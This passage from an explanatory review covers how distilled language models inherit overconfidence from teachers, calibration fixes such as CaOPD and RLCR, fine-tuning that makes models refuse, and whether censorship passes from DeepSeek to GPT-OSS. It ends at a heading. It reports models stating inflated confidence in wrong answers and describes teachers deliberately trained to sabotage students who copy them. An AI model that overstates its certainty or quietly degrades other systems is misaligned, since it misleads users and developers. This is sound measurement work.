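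The student thus gets a correction for every token it writes, even in responses that go wrong, whereas reinforcement learning typically gives one score for the whole response. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, measured how much the extra material helps. They took a small Qwen3 model's responses to maths problems, cut them off partway and let the model continue. Where the original response had failed, the model reached the right answer 77 per cent of the time with the solution in its prompt and 37 per cent without it. Where the original response had succeeded, the figures were 99 and 95 per cent. The teacher's advantage is therefore larger on the problems where the student has more reason for doubt.

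The Salesforce team studied two versions of the method. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the extra material is a correct demonstration from the dataset. In self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), the model attempts each question several times, a program checks the attempts, and a successful one becomes the extra material.

The team also asked the model to end each response with a confidence between 0 and 1. The student learns to match the teacher on these tokens, as it does on the rest of the response. Suppose the student writes "0.5" after giving that figure a probability of 0.4. The teacher, which has the solution in its prompt, gives it a probability of only 0.01. The training signal is ln(0.01/0.4), about −3.7, which makes the student much less likely to state a confidence of 0.5.

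### Why the teacher's confidence does not suit the student

Three propositions support the argument. Let μ(x) be the student's chance of answering question x correctly, and μ_T(x, z) the teacher's chance when it also sees z.

According to the first proposition, nobody can work out μ_T from the question alone if z carries information about whether the answer will be right. The same question might come with a full solution or a useless hint, and the teacher's chance of success depends on which. The estimate from the question alone with the lowest expected squared error is the average of μ_T over the possible hints. That average is μ(x), the student's own success rate, so it is the most sensible confidence for the student to state.

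The second proposition concerns entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability. If A is the response, then on average

H(A | x, z) = H(A | x) − I(A; z | x),

where H is entropy and I, the mutual information, measures how much z reveals about A. An informative hint therefore narrows the range of likely responses. The Salesforce team argues that a student trained to match these narrow distributions becomes artificially sure as well.

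The third proposition explains why the error runs towards overconfidence. The average of μ_T equals μ(x) only if good and bad hints turn up in their natural proportions, but developers deliberately choose hints that help. If the hints raise the success rate on some questions and lower it on none, then

E[μ_T(x, z)] > E[μ(x)],

and a student that learns the teacher's confidence will, on average, state too high a figure.

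Take a student that is right half the time and a teacher that, with the solution in its prompt, is right 98 per cent of the time. If the teacher says 98 per cent, it is perfectly calibrated, and a test of its calibration with the solution present would find nothing wrong. If the student says 98 per cent, its overconfidence gap is 48 points. Its average squared error, known as the Brier score, is

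0.5 × (0.98 − 1)² + 0.5 × (0.98 − 0)² ≈ 0.48,

compared with 0.25 if it says 50 per cent. The teacher needs no faulty disposition for this to happen. If training also raises the student's accuracy to 60 per cent, the gap shrinks to 38 points, although the student still states the same unjustified figure.

*PAST* (2026) proves that a teacher can always be correct and still teach the student nothing. Suppose a response is a series of ten coin flips and counts as correct only if all ten flips are the same. A student that flips at random succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher sees the student's last flip in advance and repeats it ten times, so its responses are always correct. But the student cannot know that flip in advance, so the teacher's advice at each position averages out to fifty-fifty, which is what the student does already. If the student learned only the teacher's confidence,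 it would claim certainty and be wrong 511 times out of 512.

The second proposition is a less convincing account of the student. Hossain and colleagues analysed training with the forward KL divergence, in which the teacher's distribution comes first. The ideal student then matches the average of the teacher's distributions over all possible hints, which is at least as uncertain as those distributions are on average. In their main small-model run, the student's entropy reached 0.70, against 0.49 when they trained it mostly on responses with correct answers. The Salesforce team used the reverse KL, which does not guarantee that the student's distribution will be narrow either. If two answers look equally likely from the question alone, and the teacher puts 98 per cent on whichever one its hint supports, both forms of the divergence lead the student to split its probability evenly between them.

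Stated confidence behaves differently if the teacher says "98 per cent" whichever answer its hint supports, because the average over hints is then still 98 per cent. A student could therefore spread its probability across several answers and still tell the user it is 98 per cent confident in the one it gives.

A careful teacher would not always report 98 per cent confidence, though. The propositions concern the teacher's success when it writes its own answer, whereas in on-policy training it reads the student's. A teacher that compared a wrong answer with the solution in its prompt should assign a confidence near zero. Over many responses, such judgements would average out to the student's success rate. The high confidence in the experiments suggests that the teacher often did not make this comparison. This may be because the published example demonstration from the SDFT prompts ends with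 "Confidence: 1.0", which the teacher could copy. The reported comparisons do not separate the effect of that line from the effect of seeing the solution.

*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) contains a similar proof that the student cannot eliminate the part of the teacher's behaviour that depends on hidden information. An external teacher that sees only what the student sees avoids this problem, but the student can still copy that teacher's overstated confidence. The student's internal confidence can also become unreliable without any hidden solution. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by on-policy distillation from an ordinary 32-billion-parameter teacher. Late in its reasoning, the student's token probabilities could be more concentrated in wrong attempts than in right ones.

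### How a solution removes expressions of doubt

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how seeing the solution to a problem changes what a model writes. They gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 100 maths problems that it usually got wrong, with and without the full solution in the prompt. They counted its uses of ten words that often signal doubt or rechecking, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps".

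| | Without the solution | With the full solution |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers correct | 30% | 98% |
| Average length in tokens | 13,054 | 1,873 |
| Doubt words per response | 182.5 | 8.8 |

Shorter responses account for only part of the drop, because doubt words also fell from about 14 to 5 per thousand tokens. When the researchers removed the solution's long reasoning and kept only its short final write-up, the model still got 78 per cent right but used about 160 doubt words. The amount of doubt the model expresses therefore depends strongly on what the hint contains, even though its weights don't change.

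Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct responses. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 54.8 to 51.0 per cent when it had written the responses without help, and to 20.2 per cent when it had written them with the solution in view. Because the responses were correct in both cases, the researchers attribute the damage to a style of reasoning that assumes information the student does not have. On-policy self-distillation with full solutions also reduced the model's AIME score, by about 40 per cent of its original value.

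*Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports that, after self-distillation, students that saw only the question sometimes referred to "the given solution", a more literal sign of the same problem.

These experiments measured hedging and accuracy, so they support only part of the argument about stated confidence. The effect also varies with the model. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, attributes the harm to the kind of privileged information rather than to self-distillation itself. It cites a comparison in which the same information made models that reason at length up to 17 per cent worse but helped instruction-tuned ones. The Salesforce team trained its models without extended reasoning, which may be why its students became more accurate while those of Kim and colleagues got worse.

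### Confidence before and after self-distillation

The team's main experiments used Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The science task had multiple-choice chemistry questions, and in the tool task the model had to choose the right software function and fill in its inputs. The table shows the models before and after SDFT.

| Model and task | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Overconfidence gap (points) |
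|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 31.0 → 49.1 | 89.7 → 97.2 | 58.7 → 48.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 64.7 → 67.6 | 97.1 → 99.9 | 32.4 → 32.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, science | 33.8 → 45.2 | 83.1 → 88.2 | 49.3 → 43.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, tools | 54.4 → 67.6 | 91.1 → 98.1 | 36.7 → 30.5 |

The researchers' own figures for SDFT contradict their claim that distillation worsens overconfidence and widens the gap between confidence and accuracy in almost all settings. Confidence rose in all four SDFT cases, but accuracy rose at least as much, so the gap narrowed in three and stayed the same in the fourth. Expected calibration error (ECE) also fell in all four, for example from 0.587 to 0.486 for Qwen3-8B on science. The results on the tool task are imprecise, because every SDFT accuracy figure there is a multiple of 1/68, which suggests a test of only 68 items. Qwen3-8B's improvement on that task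 would then amount to two more correct answers.

The figures show that confidence rose when it was already far too high and needed to fall for better calibration. Confidence also became less informative in some cases, as measured by how often a right answer carried a strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. For Qwen3-8B on tools, this fell from 40 to 9 per cent, because the student said it was virtually certain of nearly everything. For the same model on science, however, it rose from 31 to 39 per cent.

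The best support for the claim comes from tests on a task the student had not trained on. After SDFT on tools, Olmo's confidence on science questions rose from 83.1 to 90.3 per cent while its accuracy fell from 33.8 to 32.9, so the gap between them grew by eight points. In the other three comparisons of this kind, the gap grew by less than a point.

The hidden solution probably does not explain all of the overconfidence. Both models were already overconfident by 32 to 59 points before any distillation, and the teacher was the same model with a better prompt. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that here rewarded correct answers and used no teacher, led to slightly higher calibration error than SDPO in three of the four settings. Learning from an informed teacher was therefore not clearly worse for calibration than ordinary training on correctness.

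The researchers also describe a "scaling law of miscalibration", by which more capable models remain overconfident. After SDFT, Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all had a mean stated confidence near 100 per cent. But a comparison of 12 leading models on the chemistry questions gave mixed results. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 71.9 per cent of the time, with a mean confidence of 99.7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 had accuracy and confidence of 83.8 per cent each, and GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident. Because these models differ in many ways, the comparison cannot show how much self-distillation contributed.

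### Replacing the stated confidence

The proposed fix, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), keeps the teacher's guidance on the answer but replaces its confidence with the student's success rate. The student attempts each question several times, normally eight, and a program checks the answers. If six of the eight are right, the target confidence is 0.75. The developer replaces the stated confidence with this figure in both the student's response and the example inside the teacher's prompt, then continues training as before.

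The student's reasoning text stays the same. The confidence comes last, so neither role reads the new figure in the response while predicting the earlier parts. The figure does appear in the teacher's example, but the team found that accuracy rose at the same pace with and without the replacement.

The researchers found that four or fewer attempts per question left the student overconfident. One attempt can only give a target of 0 or 1, while eight give nine possible targets. Even with eight attempts, if the student gets a question right half the time, chance typically shifts the target by about 18 percentage points. Training on many questions can average out such errors. The researchers re-estimate the success rates during training so that the targets keep up with the student's improvement.

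These are the results when the researchers added the replacement to SDFT:

| Model and task | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Gap (points) | ECE, SDFT → CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 50.0 | 38.2 | −11.8 | 0.486 → 0.266 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 70.6 | 69.9 | −0.7 | 0.321 → 0.228 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, science | 44.8 | 52.9 | +8.1 | 0.429 → 0.176 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, tools | 72.1 | 89.1 | +17.0 | 0.304 → 0.177 |

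Accuracy stayed about the same or rose, and calibration improved in every case. This is good evidence that a student can learn skills from an informed teacher without adopting its certainty. In one example, a user asked for a Bible verse, and both students wrongly filled in optional inputs for the search. The SDFT student stated a confidence of 1.00, and the CaOPD student stated 0.10.

Qwen3-8B's gap on tools was only −0.7 points because large errors in both directions cancelled out, as its calibration error of 0.228 shows. On science, the same model became underconfident by about 12 points. Underconfidence was greater in some other tests. When Olmo trained on science and then on tools, it was right 67.6 per cent of the time on tools but stated a mean confidence of 42.7 per cent. The smallest Qwen3 model was right about 58 per cent of the time with a confidence of roughly 30 per cent. The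 paper describes this as a faithful reflection of the model's limits, but the confidence is almost 30 points too low. An underconfident model is safer than an overconfident one when mistakes have serious consequences, but its users may discard good answers or run needless checks.

The target is also the same for every answer the student gives to a question. If the student gets a question right six times out of eight, its two wrong answers receive a target of 0.75, just like its right ones. The student can learn which questions are hard for it, but this target does not directly teach it to notice a mistake in the response it has just written.

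CaOPD's calibration repair transferred better from tools to science than from science to tools. On science questions, a Qwen3-8B student trained only on tools overstated its confidence by 59 points with SDFT and understated it by 11 with CaOPD. When the student trained on science and took the tools test, its confidence was off by 33 points with SDFT and 31 with CaOPD. The researchers' claim that the repair generalises robustly therefore holds mainly for transfer from tools to science.

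CaOPD adds little computation to SDPO, which already generates and checks several attempts. With SDFT, the developer must generate eight extra responses per question during training. The finished model can state its confidence in a single response, whereas methods that compare several answers when the model is used slow down every query.

The main restriction is that the method needs a verifier, a program that can tell right answers from wrong ones. As a substitute, the team tried the share of the student's attempts that agreed with an answer from the informed teacher. For Qwen3-8B, this substitution raised the calibration error only slightly, from 0.266 to 0.271 on science and from 0.228 to 0.240 on tools. But both tasks have definite right answers, and the teacher had seen a correct demonstration. For advice or essays, there may be no such demonstration, and two good responses may not agree.

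### Penalising overconfidence in reinforcement learning

A developer can also address the problem through the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a method called RLCR, in which the model states a confidence q and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and is then p². For the student that is right half the time, saying 50 per cent earns 0.25 on average and saying 98 per cent earns about 0.02. The model cannot profit by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, since that earns nothing. A penalty for miscalibration alone would give such an answer a perfect score.

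Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward and compared it with one trained only for correctness. On questions that require combining several documents, the model trained with this reward had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the other model, and an accuracy of 62.1 per cent, compared with 63.0. On mathematics, its error was 0.10, compared with 0.26, and accuracy was almost identical. On unfamiliar tasks, its error was 0.21, well below the other model's 0.46 but still far from good calibration.

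The Salesforce team reports a much larger loss of accuracy with RLCR, whose students scored 4 to 9 points lower than GRPO students. On science, for example, Qwen3-8B reached 65.8 per cent with RLCR, 74.5 with GRPO and 80.3 with SDPO plus CaOPD. The team concludes that calibration penalties fundamentally trade skill for caution. Damani and colleagues' results show that this trade-off is not inevitable, although they used different models and tasks. RLCR also had a slightly lower calibration error than CaOPD for Olmo on science (0.229 against 0.241).

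The method seems sensitive to its set-up. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several attempts to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward of this kind. In the longest attempt, mean confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 over 437 steps, while accuracy during training varied between 69 and 81 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning from the same starting point reduced the calibration error to 0.031. The researchers had tuned the reinforcement learning only lightly. It may have failed because GRPO learns by comparing responses to the same question, so if nearly all of them state a confidence above 0.9, it has few lower figures to reward. CaOPD avoids this problem by supplying the lower figure directly.

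## Overconfidence copied from a teacher's statements

A student trained on the outputs of a teacher that overstates its confidence can learn to overstate its own, even if the teacher never saw the solution. A student can also become overconfident when the teacher's confidence is justified, because the teacher may know facts that the student does not.

### Similar answers with different confidence labels

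*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* provides the clearest evidence of copying. Its student models were trained on similar answers with different confidence figures. Qwen3-14B answered each trivia question 20 times and stated a confidence between 1 and 100. The researchers replaced these figures and fine-tuned the base version of the same model on 10,000 of the edited responses.

The main replacement came from a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations. This probe takes the activations h just before the answer and computes

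p = σ(w · h + b),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted w and b on questions with known answers, so that p estimates the chance that the answer is right. When asked which British city was a European City of Culture in 1990, for example, the model answered York with a confidence of 85. The correct answer is Glasgow. The probe lowered the figure to 66, which is better but still too high. The researchers changed the figure wherever it appeared in the response, and a judge model removed responses whose wording no longer suited it.

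The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of the original model and of students trained on different labels.

| Confidence label in the training data | ECE on trivia | ECE on three other fact tests |
|---|---|---|
| (Original model, before this training) | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| The model's own stated confidence | 0.159 | 0.522 |
| Success rate over the 20 attempts | 0.093 | 0.227 |
| How often the model gave the same answer | 0.063 | 0.236 |
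| Probe score | 0.024 | 0.113 |

The student trained on the model's own confidence figures kept nearly all of the model's miscalibration. All the students were about equally accurate, so the labels changed their confidence but hardly affected their answers. The probe-trained student also had an advantage, because its training gave extra weight to the confidence figure. Without the extra weight, its error on the other three tests was 0.129, still far below 0.522.

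The students differed most where the original model was most overconfident. The researchers sorted the trivia answers by how far the model's stated confidence exceeded the probe score. In the top quarter, the student trained on probe scores differed from the probe by an average of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for the student trained on stated confidence.

Students also copied underconfidence. On 13 per cent of questions, the probe score was far above the frequency of the model's answer, and the frequency understated the model's accuracy by 0.38. The student trained on frequencies became underconfident on these questions.

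Although the success rate estimated the model's accuracy on each training question better than the probe did, it led to twice the calibration error on the other fact tests. To find out why, the researchers made two hybrid labels. The error stayed at 0.233 when they assigned the probe's values in the order of the success rates, but fell to 0.145 when they assigned the success rates' values in the probe's order. The probe's advantage therefore came mostly from how it ranked the responses.

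The researchers suggest that a student can learn the probe's ranking because the ranking depends on information already in the model's activations. Success rates also vary for reasons not reflected in the activations, and the student can only memorise that variation question by question. This may be a weakness of CaOPD, the Salesforce method, which uses success rates as its targets. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, training on success rates left the student slightly worse calibrated than the original model, with an error of 0.109 against 0.085. The probe-trained student's error was 0.023.

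Correcting only the final confidence figure can leave the old confidence in the reasoning. The researchers also tested ConfTuner, which trains only that figure. About a fifth of responses also stated a confidence during the reasoning. Among these, the two figures differed by more than 20 points in 28 per cent of ConfTuner's responses and 0.1 per cent of the probe-trained student's.

The probe misses some kinds of overconfidence. When the model gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question regardless of the order of the options, the probe's average score was still 0.67. A student trained on such scores will remain overconfident about the mistakes the model makes consistently.

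### Confidence in token probabilities

A teacher can also pass on overconfidence without stating a figure, through the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Confidence here means the probability a model gives to its preferred option. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) trained a student classifier with 86 million parameters on five-option algebra problems, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the teacher. The training loss weighted matching the teacher's probabilities at 0.7 and choosing the correct answer at 0.3. For comparison, they trained another student to match a probe of the teacher's activations instead.

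| Source of the probabilities | Source: confidence / accuracy (%) | Student: confidence / accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own answers | 74.5 / 44.7 | 48 / 26.6 |
| Probe of the teacher's activations | 52 / 50.3 | 35.5 / 29.4 |

The teacher's overconfidence gap was about 30 points and its student's was 21, while the probe's gap was 2 points and its student's was 6. The probe's student was much better calibrated than the teacher's, but neither student's gap matched its source's. One reason may be that, as with hidden solutions, a student that cannot predict which option the teacher will favour spreads its probability over several, so its confidence falls along with its accuracy.

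Brown and Russell present the result as a transfer of miscalibration. The comparison supports this, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A small model trained only on correct answers may also be overconfident, so the teacher may not account for the whole 21-point gap. Both students scored not far above the 20 per cent they would get by guessing.

Even a well-calibrated teacher can produce an overconfident student if the training data omit the teacher's uncertainty. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues showed this in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), using language models that had only been pretrained. The teachers' next-token predictions were very well calibrated, with calibration errors of 0.4 to 0.6 per cent. A student with 198 million parameters was also well calibrated when it learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities, but it became overconfident when it learned only from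 the teacher's most likely token.

Suppose the text "The museum opens at" continues with "nine" 60 per cent of the time and "ten" 40 per cent of the time, and the teacher's probabilities match these rates. A student that copies both probabilities will also be calibrated. But if the student is trained only on the teacher's most likely token, which is always "nine" here, it learns to predict "nine" with near certainty, although it will be right only 60 per cent of the time.

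Busbridge and colleagues found that this error was smaller with larger teachers, presumably because a better model's preferred token is right more often. Training on at least thirty times as much text made the error larger, since the student learned the misleading target more thoroughly. When the student trained on the teacher's full probabilities instead, more text improved its calibration. Even with well-calibrated teachers, the student's overconfidence therefore depends on the teacher's ability and the length of training.

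These are older models without post-training, but the same reasoning applies to generated text. Sampling responses according to the teacher's probabilities preserves the proportions of both continuations over many examples. Always taking the most likely token, or keeping only the best-rated of several responses, makes the less likely continuations rarer, so the student's training data reflects less of the teacher's uncertainty.

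Some methods give less weight to a teacher's probabilities when the teacher is unsure. In *Distilling What Matters* (Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty, 2026), a 3-billion-parameter student's median gain from a 7-billion-parameter teacher was 4 per cent where the teacher was confident and 0.5 per cent where it was uncertain. The paper's method skips training updates when the teacher is unusually uncertain and the student is not. This can protect correct answers, but a student can also be certain and wrong. The paper's main tests measure text quality and answer accuracy, not calibration.

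### Facts that the student does not know

Confident training text can also cause trouble when it is entirely correct. Suppose that a user asks when the lighthouse at Port Ellery, an invented place, opened. The generator knows and writes, "It opened in 1874." Before training, the student would begin its reply with "It opened in" 40 per cent of the time and would otherwise admit that it did not know. After that opening, it would give 1874 a probability of 1 per cent. Its loss on the generator's response is

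−ln 0.40 − ln 0.01 ≈ 0.9 + 4.6 = 5.5.

Training reduces this loss by making both the opening words and the year more likely. Learning the year helps only with this question, but the opening words fit any question about when a building opened, including those the student cannot answer. After thousands of similar examples, the student begins nearly every such reply with "It opened in" and then has to supply a year, even if it hasn't learned the correct one. It has learned the generator's confident wording without the knowledge that justified it.

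Knowledge-aligned fine-tuning tries to prevent this by removing from the student's training answers any facts it does not already know. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base and 3,468 conversations from a crowd-sourced collection. GPT-5 mini split each answer into separate claims and wrote five questions about each factual one. The base model answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got an answer supporting it and no more than two got an answer contradicting it. GPT-5 mini then removed the unknown claims, about a fifth of the factual ones, and turned the answer into a refusal if too little remained.

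The researchers asked the resulting model for biographies of 500 people and checked its claims against Wikipedia. Evidence supported 56 per cent of its claims, compared with 36 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations. On 500 more varied subjects, the supported share rose from 77 to 84 per cent. Average performance on four tests of general ability fell by only 0.9 points.

Much of the improvement came from the model saying less. It declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies, compared with 4 after ordinary fine-tuning, and the total number of supported claims fell by half. The main score for biographies rose from 34 to 76 per cent, but every refusal counts as fully correct. Most refusals were well placed, since nearly all concerned people about whom the ordinary model had invented facts. On the broader test, however, the model also refused to describe some well-known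 subjects.

Training the student on its own answers did not solve the problem. When Becker and colleagues replaced the human answers to factual questions with the base model's own, 34 per cent of the claims in the student's biographies were supported, slightly fewer than with the human answers. A model's own text stays closer to what the model has already learned, but it also includes the model's false statements.

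A more direct test of the cause varied the share of known claims in the training answers. Each version of the training set used the same prompts, with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals.

| Known claims in the training data (% of factual claims) | Supported claims, varied subjects (%) | Supported claims, biographies (%) | Biographies refused (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84.7 | 51.8 | 214 |
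| 50 | 78.7 | 39.5 | 13 |
| 0 | 79.0 | 39.1 | 4 |

Each training set contained the same number of refusals, but they had a large effect only when all the other answers kept to what the model knew. This supports the idea that a student learns when to answer from how the examples compare with its own knowledge. If many examples assert things it does not know, it no longer learns to refuse when it lacks the answer.

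The results for 50 and 0 per cent are nearly identical, so the harm does not grow steadily with the share of unknown claims. The original conversations, in which 79 per cent of the factual claims were known, gave similar results, although they lacked the added refusals. Partly cleaning the data may therefore help little. The test used one model and one dataset, and the number of claims per answer also varied.

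People wrote the original answers in this study. A large generator probably states even more facts that a small student does not know than people do, but Becker and colleagues did not test a large generator. The generator's admissions of ignorance would not remove the mismatch, because they reflect the limits of the generator's knowledge and not the student's.

### Bluffing and forgetting

Training on new facts can also make the student less accurate on facts it already knows. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew reliably and 8,000 it did not. They then tested it on other facts it had known before training. Its accuracy on these rose to 93 per cent as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy did not fall in this way when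 they trained the model only on known facts.

They considered three explanations. The model might have learned to answer whether or not it knew, as in the lighthouse example. It might have run out of room for more facts. Or the new facts might have interfered with similar old ones. To tell these apart, they taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million realistic names, its accuracy on old facts fell by 39 points, but with codes it never fell by more than 4.

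Neither of the first two explanations predicts this difference, because both kinds of name required the model to assert and store the same number of new facts. Partly realistic names had intermediate effects. With 10,000 facts, the drops were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, increasing with the names' similarity to real cities in the model's activations.

A simple model of memory explains why similarity matters. Let k be the internal representation of a place and u_y the output direction for a country y. If one training step teaches the model that new place j is in country a, the score of country y for an old place h changes by approximately

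η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩,

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction, and ⟨ , ⟩ measures overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because the two names have similar representations. The code has less overlap with Milan, so it disturbs that fact less.

Kaplan and colleagues have good evidence that interference causes forgetting, but their test cannot rule out bluffing. They tested only questions that the model used to answer correctly, and they counted a wrong answer to one of these as a hallucination. A model that had learned to bluff about unfamiliar places could still get them all right. The biographies and refusals in Becker and colleagues' study are a better test of bluffing. Forgetting and bluffing can occur together, and both make a student model wrong more often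 without making it sound less sure.

Forgetting is easier to prevent without changing the data. The researchers added a penalty that kept the model's token probabilities close to those of a frozen copy saved after one pass over the known facts. This reduced forgetting from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Unlike the Salesforce teachers, the frozen copy was given no extra information. Training only the model's attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model learned just 1 per cent of the new ones. This second method could suit a developer who wants a generator's style or skills but not its facts.

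The same remedies worked on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset whose answers came from an older OpenAI model. Accuracy on known facts was 2.6 points below the base model's after ordinary fine-tuning, but 3.1 points above it when the penalty was added. Of these experiments, this one most resembles ordinary training on a generator's text, but it measured forgetting, not confidence.

### Students with faults their teachers lack

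A student's errors after distillation may not resemble its teacher's. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, created teachers that harm their students, to stop others from copying a model without permission. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B with one reward for correct answers and another for text that a much smaller model would be unlikely to write. The teacher's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems stayed at about 65 per cent, but the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter student that learned from it fell from 41 to 17 per cent. When the researchers reversed the sign of the second reward, the student's accuracy rose to 52 per cent.

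Zhan and colleagues then examined questions that the harmed students had answered correctly before distillation. After distillation, these students often gave fluent but false answers to the factual questions. Zhan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had taught the teacher to guess confidently and that distillation passed this behavior to the students. They did not measure confidence in the teacher or the students, so this remains a hypothesis.

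The students would also reach a correct answer, start checking it and switch to a wrong one, which looks more like too much doubt. A teacher that continued the same partial responses kept the correct answer 89 to 95 per cent of the time, so the students cannot simply have copied this fault from the teacher.

Ordinary teachers can also give misleading corrections. For each question, the researchers compared a student's right and wrong responses to see which fitted the teacher's token probabilities better. With an unmodified Qwen3-32B as teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the wrong response fitted better on about 35 per cent of the easier mathematics prompts and 66 per cent of a set of very hard academic questions. In these cases, on-policy distillation could make the student more confident in a wrong answer, even if the teacher would have answered correctly by itself.

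### Confidence in longer tasks

The mismatch may matter more for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Suppose a teacher succeeds at each of ten independent steps 99 per cent of the time. It completes the task 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90 per cent of the time, so a stated confidence of 90 per cent is justified. A student that succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time completes the task only 60 per cent of the time. If it has copied the teacher's confidence, it is overconfident by 30 points, although its success rate at each step is only 4 points lower.

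Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, call this kind of mismatch the calibration-transfer gap. They define it as the miscalibration that appears when a confidence estimate that is accurate for the teacher is applied to the student's attempts. The student is less capable than the teacher, and it also makes different mistakes early in a task, which lead it into situations the teacher rarely encounters. The teacher's calibration is therefore weak evidence of the student's.

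None of the survey's 120 core papers tests whether a student agent's confidence matches how often it completes whole tasks. On-policy distillation might narrow the gap between confidence and completion rate because it trains the student on situations that it reaches itself, but Lin and colleagues found no study that had tested this.

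## Traits that pass to some students and not to others

Two experiments published in July 2026 tested whether an American model picks up political censorship from a Chinese teacher model, and they got opposite results. In both experiments, the teacher and student had different starting models. The differences between the two designs suggest what determines whether a student inherits a trait.

### A finance model that did not inherit censorship

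Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) work at CTGT, a company that distils and sells models. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, they used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, then tested whether the student had also started avoiding subjects that the Chinese government censors. They ran the teacher on their own machines because some companies that host it block sensitive questions themselves.

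A model that avoids painful subjects about China may avoid painful subjects in general. To tell these two habits apart, the team wrote 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and one about a similar event elsewhere. One pair covers the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. DeepSeek blamed the Chinese famine on bad weather and mismanagement and declined to give a death toll. It blamed the Ukrainian famine on Stalin and forced collectivisation and gave a death toll of three to five million.

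Four judge models, each from a different American company, scored every answer from 0 to 100 for censorship. The gap is the score for the Chinese question minus the score for its partner, averaged over the pairs. The table shows the results for the 76 pairs on core political topics.

| Model | Questions about China | Matched questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
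| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by DeepSeek | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by itself | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |

The student shows no sign of the teacher's censorship, although the test could have missed a slight effect. The student scored higher on the Chinese question in 49 per cent of its 73 valid pairs, with a margin of error of about 11 points because there were so few pairs. The other 76 pairs concern politically significant economic events, such as a freeze on deposits at banks in Henan province. Over all 152 pairs, the teacher's gap was 32 points, while the three versions of GPT-OSS-120B had gaps between 2.6 and 3.9 points.

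The training was very narrow. In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, the company's founder, posting as cgorlla, explains that the researchers inserted a hint where the student's reasoning went wrong, then trained the student on about 100 tokens of the corrected continuation. A reader quoted the company's report as listing 220 training prompts, 176 examples for on-policy training and 181 responses for supervised fine-tuning. None of them touched on sensitive Chinese subjects.

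Several readers objected that a few hundred finance examples could hardly teach a model to censor political history. cgorlla replied that the team had expected the result, but that most companies distil for narrow tasks like this one and the debate needed data. That reasonably justifies the experiment as a test for banks, but it doesn't show that the result holds for general assistants.

The company also found that, in every training run, the student trained on its own corrected answers did as well on financial reasoning as the one trained on DeepSeek's. This makes the null result less surprising, because if DeepSeek's text gave the student no more skill than its own text did, the training may have passed on very little that was particular to DeepSeek.

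The company also has an interest in the outcome. Its founder told Semafor, a news site, that financial firms hesitate to use models based on Chinese ones partly because they fear inherited censorship. CTGT says that it does not use Chinese models in the products it sells, so the interest is indirect. Semafor notes that the study covers only one pair of models and does not establish why the censorship did not pass. GPT-OSS-120B was not censored in this way before the experiment, so the study did not test the Semafor reporter's conclusion that censorship is easy to remove.

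### A general assistant that did

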